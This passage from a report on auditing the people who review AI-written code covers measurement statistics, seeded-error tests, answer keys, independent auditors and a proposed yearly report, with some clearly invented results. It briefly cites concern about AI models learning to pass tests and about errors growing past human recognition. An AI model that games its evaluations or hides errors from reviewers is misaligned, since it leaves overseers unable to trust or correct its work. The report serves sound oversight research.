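Measuring sensitivity (d′) precisely takes more data than many managers would expect. Gan and Gan calculate that a test with 100 faulty and 100 sound items gives d′ a standard error of about 0.25 when reviewers catch half of the errors with 5% false alarms. The difference between two such tests has a standard error of about 0.35, so a fall in d′ from 2.12 to 1.67, like the less able team's in the first section's table, could easily be chance. Adding 300 sound items to each test reduces its standard error to 0.16, because most of the uncertainty comes from the small number of false alarms.

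### Estimating how fast skill fades

Gan and Gan also describe how to use repeated tests to estimate the share of skill that survives from one period to the next. The company calculates each reviewer's unaided d′² and subtracts the d′² of people without the relevant training. It also records how much unaided practice and training each reviewer gets. It then fits

next score = survival rate × current score + effect of practice and training

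A simple regression overstates how fast skill fades because part of each score is luck, which does not carry over to the next test. If 85% of skill survives but luck causes 30% of the variation in scores, the regression estimates that only about 60% survives. To correct this, Gan and Gan divide each test into two halves and use one half's score as a statistical instrument for the other. Luck in one half is unrelated to luck in the other, so what the halves have in common reflects lasting differences between people.

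One test of one team is still too imprecise for this purpose. In Gan and Gan's illustration, d′² has a standard error of about 0.8, while the skill lost in one period is 0.37. The company would have to combine results from many reviewers or wait longer between tests. If it waits four periods, the regression estimates the share of skill that survives all four, which is 52% when 85% survives each period.

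The same tests can show whether reviewers make full use of their tools. As in the earlier example, a reviewer with an unaided d′ of 1.5 and an independent tool with a d′ of 2 should reach 2.5 together. If they reach only 2.2, the reviewer may be deferring to the tool, or the two may be missing the same errors.

These measurements do not show that a tool caused the loss of skill. To test this, Gan and Gan propose a staggered rollout, in which every team eventually gets the tool, in random order. The company tests everyone before the rollout and then regularly tests them without the tool. Teams still waiting for the tool show what would have happened without it, including the effects of a busy season or a new AI agent. The analysis has to adjust for the date, because more teams have the tool as time passes. The company could also give extra training to randomly chosen teams to find out whether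 training prevents the decline.

### Watching for drift between rounds

A problem may go unnoticed for months between yearly tests. If the company also seeds errors in reviewers' ordinary work, it can follow the results on a control chart, a method Walter Shewhart developed for factories in the 1920s. The chart has a centre line at the usual catch rate and limits three standard errors on either side. The company should investigate any result outside the limits.

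With 50 seeded errors a month and a usual catch rate of 80%, the limits are about 63% and 97%. If the catch rate falls to 70%, each month has only a 14% chance of crossing the lower limit, so the chart takes about seven months on average to signal the fall. A cumulative chart detects the same fall in about four months because it adds up small shortfalls. Each month the company adds 75% minus the observed catch rate to a running total, resets the total to zero if it becomes negative, and investigates when it exceeds 15 percentage points. If the monthly results vary only by chance, either chart would give a false signal less than once in 20 years on average.

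In practice they will vary more because reviewers and errors differ, so the company should set its limits from at least a year of its own data. It should not move the centre line every year, because a decline of two points a year could then continue indefinitely without a signal. It should also chart the false-alarm rate separately and keep the seeding rate constant.

### The answer key

All these calculations assume that the company knows which changes are faulty. *PROBE* collected 2,457 bugs that were in 20 code repositories at the start of 2025 and that maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. It estimated that maintainers would fix 5,200 to 5,900 such bugs within five years, so an answer key based on the first 18 months would contain fewer than half of them. To keep rounds comparable, the company should wait equally long before scoring each one, or rescore all of them whenever the key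 changes.

Some items in an answer key are wrong. An AI agent that audited the *PROBE* bugs rejected 8.5% of them, and a manual check of a sample of 100 rejected 12. The agent and the manual check agreed on only six of those 12, barely more than expected by chance. If 12% of the supposed errors in a test are sound code, reviewers who catch 90% of real errors and flag 10% of sound code would appear to catch only about 80% of errors.

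Items that seem sound can also contain real bugs, as the AI agents' unlisted findings in *PROBE* showed. A reviewer who finds such a bug should get credit rather than have the report counted as a false alarm. The company should therefore have experts check every unexpected finding, without telling them who reported it or in which year. *CR-Bench-v2* records correct reports of other problems separately from catches of the known defect, and a test for people could do the same.

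Experts do not always agree. When three developers labelled 60 review comments for *CR-Bench-v2*, agreement between pairs ranged from 0.48 to 0.75. Three AI judges agreed on which review system was better but gave different absolute scores. Because scores can depend on who assigns them, new scorers should also score a sample of old answers. Two experts should judge each disputed item separately before a third decides, and the company should report results with and without the items that remain in dispute.

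Scorers need testing as well. Kwon found that manual scoring had counted claims in four empty answers. In a test, a rebuilt scoring procedure rejected all 12 fabricated claims and none of the 12 real ones. Test results can also expose mistakes in the answer key. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) relies on the fact that people who do well on a test should usually do better on each of its items. If the best reviewers "miss" an error that the weakest ones "catch", an expert should look at that item again.

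*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) suggests that researchers who have already worked on a question can give well-informed judgments of AI-written research on it. The team gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, so the agents could not look up the answers. They then asked researchers who had written those papers, and had spent months on the same questions, to review the results. Both reviewers rejected the AI's paper, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Ordinary peer review is less consistent. The paper cites experiments at NeurIPS, a large AI conference, in which two committees disagreed on about a quarter of decisions.

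A company could use the original researchers' criticisms of the AI-written papers as an answer key and count how many its own reviewers find. But the researchers knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach. Their criticisms are also judgments, with no objective test to confirm them. The papers would make poor anchor items because reviewers could look up the original research once it was published. The test would also need sound papers, to show whether reviewers recognise poor work or reject everything. Kirgis and colleagues could not tell which was true of the AI reviewers that repeatedly rejected the agents' drafts, because neither paper was good.

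### Errors that nobody can recognise

No test can count the missed errors that nobody can recognise, because someone has to know an error exists before it can enter the answer key. Gan and Gan accept the same limit for their framework, which does not cover "errors beyond human evaluation".

A catch rate that counts only the errors experts can recognise could look stable while oversight gets worse. Suppose experts can recognise 90 of every 100 errors an AI system makes in the first year, but only 60 of every 100 in the third, because its work has become harder to understand. If reviewers catch 80% of the recognisable errors in both years, the measured catch rate stays at 80%, but the share of all errors caught falls from 72% to 48%. Failures in use may later reveal some of the uncounted errors, and an error that experts could not explain even after a failure would be a warning sign. But a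 lack of such failures would not show that there are no uncounted errors.

### Three invented years

A company could publish five results rather than a single number, which would mix several changes that can cancel each other out. The five are: the pool's unaided performance on anchor items, the returning panel's performance on those items, unaided performance on fresh errors, performance with tools (including on errors the tool misses), and performance on seeded errors in ordinary work. The table shows three years of invented results for a company with 60 reviewers. In each round, every reviewer sees ten anchor errors, ten fresh errors without tools, ten fresh errors with tools, and 30 sound changes. At ten minutes per change, the test takes each person ten hours, spread over several sessions.

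| Invented results | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor errors caught by the pool, unaided | 80% | 79% | 71% |
| False alarms on sound anchor changes | 10% | 11% | 10% |
| d′ on anchor items | 2.12 | 2.03 | 1.83 |
| Anchor errors caught by the 33 returning reviewers | 80% | 79% | 80% |
| Fresh errors caught, unaided | 80% | 70% | 60% |
| Fresh errors the first-year pool would have caught | 80% | 71% | 71% |
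| Fresh errors caught with tools | 86% | 83% | 88% |
| Errors the tool misses, caught with the tool on | 72% | 62% | 40% |
| The same errors, caught with the tool off | 75% | 66% | 54% |
| Seeded errors caught in ordinary work | 78% | 70% | 68% |
| False alarms in ordinary work | 8% | 5% | 3% |

The pool caught about the same share of anchor errors in the first two years, but that share dropped by eight percentage points in the third. With 600 reviews per round and the correlation used earlier, the 95% confidence interval for the drop is about 1 to 15 points. False alarms barely changed and d′ fell, so greater reluctance to flag does not by itself explain the drop.

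The returning reviewers did as well as before. The decline came from the 27 people who replaced colleagues before the third round. They caught 60% of the anchor errors. Practice at taking the test could still have offset a small loss of skill among the returning reviewers.

The catch rate for fresh errors fell by ten points each year, but for different reasons. After equating, the first-year reviewers would have caught 71% of the second year's fresh errors, so most of the first fall, nine points, came from harder errors. The company had switched to a new AI agent in the second year. The third year's errors were no harder, and the second fall came from the change in reviewers. With 40 fresh errors a year, the nine-point estimate is only about twice its standard error, so the company should wait for another round before relying on it.

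Performance with tools was highest in the third year because the company had bought a better tool. A company that published only this figure would report an improvement. On errors that the tool missed, the catch rate fell from 62% to 40%. Part of that fall is unavoidable, since a better tool leaves only the harder errors. But reviewers caught 54% of the same errors with the tool off, so relying on the tool probably lowered their catch rate by about 14 percentage points. This is the least certain result in the table, because it comes from only eight errors and about 120 reviews in each condition.

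In ordinary work, the catch rate fell from 78% to 68% over the three years, while false alarms fell from 8% to 3%. These rates give a d′ of 2.18 in the first year and 2.35 in the third, so reviewers using their tools could tell faulty from sound code at least as well as before, but they had become more reluctant to flag it. If they had kept their first-year cutoff for flagging, they would have caught about 80% of the seeded errors in the third year instead of 68%.

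## Who runs the audit and what follows from the results

The company in the invented example could publish only its catch rate with tools and withhold its less flattering results. Whether a customer or regulator sees those results depends on who runs the test and who has a right to the data.

### Who should run the test

The reviewers' own managers can test them cheaply and act on the results the same day. But a low score makes the managers look bad, so they have a reason to choose easy errors or warn reviewers that a test is coming. GAO found that US airport screeners detected fewer items when headquarters ran the covert tests than when local staff did. A separate internal team, like the quality division that prepares mock cases at Houston's forensic laboratory, has less to lose from a low score and can still work with confidential code. It still reports to the same executives, though, who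 may not want bad news just before a product launch.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that outsiders are right to be sceptical of AI companies "checking their own homework". But an outside evaluator whom the company picks and pays may be little better. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) studied this problem in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Auditors often charged less than the measurements cost to take, so some had probably never taken them. Independent technicians then measured the pollution themselves and found that 29% of audits had falsely reported a reading below the legal limit.

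Duflo and colleagues changed the audit system for a random half of 473 factories. Each of these factories was randomly assigned an auditor, who was paid a fixed fee from a central fund. Technicians rechecked a random sample of the pollution readings without warning, and in the second year auditors' pay depended on their accuracy. False reports of compliance fell by 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, so better auditors do not explain the result. The experiment cannot show which of the changes mattered most. Also, a pollution reading is easier to repeat than a test of people.

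A regulator could force companies to give it access and test them all in the same way. But few regulators employ people who know a company's code well enough to judge whether a planted fault is realistic. Companies could also all prepare for the same test if there were a single national one.

Under one proposed arrangement, an internal team outside the reviewers' line of management would run the yearly round. An outside evaluator would keep the sealed anchor items, rescore a random fifth of the answers and sometimes run a test itself. The company would pay the evaluator through a common fund but would not choose it. The regulator would decide what the company must report and could inspect the raw data. Brundage and colleagues would add a body that oversees the auditors, for example by having a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access.

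### Individual scores and public results

Reviewers can use their individual scores to see what to practise, but a test of ten seeded errors is too short to identify a weak reviewer or to justify a decision about anyone's career. If 60 reviewers each caught 80% of errors in the long run, nearly a third of them would score six or lower at least once in three yearly tests by chance alone.

Averaging scores across all reviewers reduces the effect of luck but can hide a reviewer who approves everything. One proposal is that reviewers see their own results, managers see only the group's, and a trainer outside their management chain offers a much longer test to anyone who scores very low. Minimum scores for individuals are easier to justify where one person's miss can kill someone, as in airport screening, provided the test is long enough to measure individuals reliably.

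Publishing the results lets customers and staff hold a company to account, but it also gives the company a reason to make the test easier. Brundage and colleagues recommend that the board, and in some cases the regulator, receive the full audit report, while the public gets a summary that the auditor has confirmed is fair. For an audit of reviewers, the public summary would include the pool's catch rates and false-alarm rates. The raw data and the types of error that reviewers most often miss would go only to the regulator, because an attacker could exploit knowledge of those types. Readers could compare a company's results with its own earlier ones, but not with those of a competitor that used different errors.

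### Planting errors without releasing them

In August 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota used false names to send four small changes to the maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. They intended each change to contain a flaw, to see whether the maintainers would accept it. *An open letter to the Linux community* (University of Minnesota, 2021) explains that the researchers did not ask permission because the maintainers would then have been watching for flawed changes.

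The study was a poor measurement as well as a breach of trust. One of the four changes was correct because the researchers had misunderstood how that part of the kernel works, and a maintainer rightly accepted it. The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board found that developers had caught or ignored everything invalid (Lu, *Re: Report on University of Minnesota Breach-of-Trust Incident*, 2021). IEEE S&P (2021), the security conference that had accepted the researchers' paper, noted that the developers did not necessarily reject the three flawed changes because of their flaws. Even if they did catch all three, that result would be plausible with a long-run catch rate as low as 37%.

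In April 2021, the same research group sent more poor-quality changes, this time in good faith, and the maintainers suspected another experiment. Because they could not tell which of the university's changes were deliberate tests, they re-examined 435 of them. This took more than 80 developers, according to TechRadar's *More than 80 Linux devs called on to help to fix 'mess'*. They found that 349 changes were correct, 39 still needed fixing and 25 had been wrong but were already fixed by other developers. Almost all of these 64 errors were honest mistakes that had passed review, so the clean-up showed more about what kernel reviewers miss than the experiment did. The catch rate is still unknown because nobody counted the faulty changes that reviewers had rejected.

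A slip is more dangerous when the planted item is a real explosive. On 2 January 2010, Slovak border police hid explosives in passengers' luggage without their knowledge for a sniffer-dog exercise at Poprad-Tatry airport. About 90 grams of plastic explosive then flew to Dublin in an electrician's bag. According to The Irish Times' *Slovaks say exercise 'a silly mistake'*, the dog found one sample, and its handler left for another job and forgot to remove a second. CBS News' *Slovaks* reports that the dog missed the second sample. According to DW's *Security botch-up* (2010), the border police chief told reporters that a dog had found the explosives. Because these accounts conflict, the exercise left no clear result for the sample that reached Dublin.

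The pilot learned about the explosive before take-off and decided to fly, since it could not go off without a detonator. The handler's superiors heard about it only on Monday, and the police chief said they would have postponed the flight. The Irish Times' *Slovakian comedy of errors* reports that a warning went to a baggage-handling company instead of Dublin's airport authority and did not indicate an emergency. On Tuesday, Irish police raided the electrician's flat and held him for several hours. Slovakia stopped these tests.

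For a software company, the two cases suggest the following controls, all of them proposals:

- Before planting an error, the test team enters it in a register, with its exact location, the correct version, the person responsible and a deadline for removal.
- Once the reviewer has decided, the system restores the correct version, whether or not the reviewer caught the error, and a separate check confirms this.
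- The release system blocks any release that still contains a registered error, and blocks all releases if it cannot read the register.
- Someone with the authority to stop a release is always on call, and must acknowledge every warning about a failed removal.

Suppose the company plants 600 errors a year and reviewers approve 120 of them. If staff remove these by hand and forget 1%, about one planted error a year reaches customers. A release check that independently misses 1% of the forgotten errors would reduce this to about one every 80 years. But if both safeguards rely on the register, they are not independent, because an error that was never entered could get past both. The system should therefore make it impossible to plant an error without creating a register entry.

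Where releasing even one planted error would be unacceptable, such as in software for an insulin pump, the company can plant errors only in offline copies that have no route to release. The IEEE S&P committee believed that an experiment on a simulated project would have been at least as scientifically valuable as the Linux study, with much less potential for harm. Reviewers might recognise an offline copy as a test, unless they do all their first reviews on copies.

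### Consent, workload and jobs

The Linux kernel community's *Researcher Guidelines* now require explicit agreement from each developer who takes part in such research. The guidelines explain that developers have consented to receive good-faith contributions, which excludes deliberately flawed ones. The Minnesota researchers went to their university's ethics board only after the conference had accepted their paper, and they gave the board too little detail. *Ethics in Computer Security Research* (2025) describes the affair as arguably one reason the field has paid more attention to ethics, including by creating new review committees.

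An employer can get reviewers' consent to seeding without revealing which items are planted. A reader commenting on LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021) similarly argued that when companies send staff fake phishing emails, management has approved the exercise and employees have usually accepted monitoring as a condition of their work. Reviewers who know about seeding may look harder, but this will not distort the trend if the company tells them the same thing every year.

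But employees can't easily refuse, so their agreement alone is weak protection. A stronger arrangement, also a proposal, would have staff representatives agree in writing on what the company measures, who sees the results, how long the company keeps individual results and how a reviewer can challenge a score. It would also bar the company from using seeded-error results in decisions about pay or dismissal. Local employment and data-protection law may require more.

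The workload is modest. In the invented example, 60 reviewers each spend ten hours on the yearly test. Another 50 planted errors a month, at ten minutes each, bring the total to about 700 hours a year, or less than half of one full-time job, plus preparation. The company should take these hours out of reviewers' normal workload, since otherwise the test would leave them less time to find real errors. Planted errors can also exploit reviewers' good faith, as when one Linux maintainer patiently taught a supposed beginner how to correct a change that the sender knew was bad.

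*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which a person reviews the output but lacks what effective review requires, such as time, expertise or authority. It recommends checking whether reviewers have the organisational protection to judge independently, and whether they could change outcomes in practice. If a reviewer catches a fault and a manager overrules them, the reviewer has still done the job, so the company should count overruled catches separately from misses.

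### When the score becomes a target

In *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco (2026) warn that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. They cite Volkswagen, whose engineers wrote software that recognised an emissions test and changed how the car performed during it. Gasser and colleagues are mainly concerned with AI models that learn to pass tests, and think people pursue a measure less single-mindedly than models do. But reviewers and managers whose jobs depend on a score have obvious reasons to game it.

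Reviewers may learn what seeded errors look like and search for those. Gasser and colleagues list a gap between test gains and real-world outcomes as a warning sign, and *Builder, Defender, Breaker* suggests measuring it by dividing the miss rate for errors the AI system makes itself (natural errors) by the miss rate for independently seeded ones. If reviewers miss 30% of natural errors and 20% of seeded ones, the ratio is 1.5. If they miss 30% and 10% the next year, the ratio is 3, and they have improved only at finding seeded errors. To detect this, experts should re-examine a random sample of approved work every year and recalculate the ratio. This takes a lot of expert time when errors are rare. If one approved change in 100 contains an error, experts have to read about 3,000 to find 30. Lijo planned a similar check, but the AI model that drafted the briefs made no natural errors in 140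 of them.

Over-flagging is easier to expose. A team with a d′ of 2.12 can raise its catch rate from 80% to 95% just by objecting more readily, but its false-alarm rate rises from 10% to about 32%. Out of 900 sound changes, it would send back about 285 instead of 90. The company should therefore never reward or publish a catch rate without the false-alarm rate.

A manager who wants a good result can choose errors that everyone spots. Drawing the fresh errors at random prevents this only if the person who draws them has nothing to gain from the score. The anchor items are a second safeguard, because nobody can make them easier without changing the record.

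To prevent selective publication, the company should commit to a plan before anyone sees the results. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors register their questions, metrics and criteria for success in advance. The company could register its plan with the outside evaluator, then publish every registered round, including any it abandoned. Gasser and colleagues favour several measures that constrain each other rather than a single combined score.

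They also propose that every measure expire unless an independent review confirms that it still tracks what it is meant to track. A company can let measures expire and still meet the need for a long, unchanged series if it stops using an expired measure for decisions but runs it alongside its replacement for at least one more round.

### Deciding the response in advance

A company should decide how it will respond to a bad result before it gets one. Every remedy costs money or slows the work, so a company that waits will be tempted to explain the result away. One possible rule is to treat a decline as confirmed when the fall is statistically significant both in the yearly round and in a repeat within three months that uses sealed items and different reviewers. Luck alone would produce two such falls less than 0.1% of the time. But if each test has an 80% chance of detecting a real decline,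 both will detect it only 64% of the time. The company should therefore take cheap, reversible steps, such as adding a second reviewer for high-risk changes, after the first bad result, without waiting for the repeat. It should also compare each round with the first one, so that the baseline stays fixed, as with the control chart.

The right response depends on which result has fallen. The pairings in the table are also proposals.

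| What the tests show | Response |
|---|---|
| Returning reviewers catch fewer anchor errors unaided | Protected time for unaided work, and retraining on the classes of error they miss |
| The pool gets worse but returning reviewers do not | New reviewers approve changes only with an experienced colleague until they pass a test |
| Declared results hold steady but reviewers catch fewer seeded errors in ordinary work | More reviewers, fewer changes per person and no speed targets |
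| New errors have become harder to catch | More information about what the AI agent did, and no AI-written code where the catch rate is below a set minimum |
| Reviewers catch fewer of the errors that their tool misses | Reviewers record their own verdict before they see the tool's |
| More errors escape than the company's limit allows | Slower release until the number is back within the limit |

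The company can use the measured catch rate to decide how much to change. If the rate falls from 80% to 70%, reviewers miss 30 errors in 100 instead of 20, and the company would have to release a third fewer AI-written changes to keep the monthly number of escaped errors constant. It could instead assign a second reviewer to every change, which would cut the misses to 9 in 100 if the two reviewers missed errors independently, though in practice they will miss some of the same ones. If the company retrains its reviewers, it should test them again at six months, because the gains from training had faded by then in the trial of *BMJ* reviewers.

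### A yearly report

A developer could publish the following page every year. It is a proposed template, and the last column suggests what a regulator could require.

| Entry | What the company reports | Legal requirement? |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Type of AI output, share of it that people review, number of reviewers, how many joined and left | Yes |
| Independence | Who ran the test, who chose and paid the evaluator, what the evaluator checked | Yes |
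| Plan | Date of registration and every later change | Yes |
| Conditions | Instructions, time, tools, information available, share of faulty items, changes since the last round | Yes |
| Unaided results on anchor items | Catch rate, false-alarm rate and d′ for every year so far, with margins of error | Yes |
| Returning reviewers | The same figures for people who took part before | Voluntary, if the group is large enough to protect individuals |
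| New errors | Catch rate by class and severity | To the regulator only |
| Work with tools | Catch rate overall and for errors that the tool misses | Yes |
| Seeded errors in ordinary work | Number planted, caught, recognised as tests and removed, and any that were released | Yes |
| Natural errors | Number of approved items re-examined, and errors found in them | Yes |
| Answer key | Disputed and corrected items | To the regulator only |
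| Action | Thresholds set in advance, whether results crossed them, what the company did | Yes |
| Validity | Events that would make the results out of date, such as a new AI agent, and the date of the next round | Yes |

The first entry matters because a catch rate covers only the work that reaches a reviewer. If people review half of an agent's changes and catch 80% of the faults in them, they catch 40% of all its faults, assuming the other half contains as many. The company should also name who is responsible for the report. *Beyond Accuracy* recommends recording who justifies an assessment, who can scrutinise it and what triggers action.

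A regulator would do better not to start with a minimum catch rate, because a company could meet it by testing reviewers on easier errors. It could instead penalise companies that skip an audit round, hide one or fail to carry out the response they promised. In Gujarat, factories polluted less once their auditors reported more truthfully. The dirtiest factories, which faced the harshest penalties, made the largest cuts.
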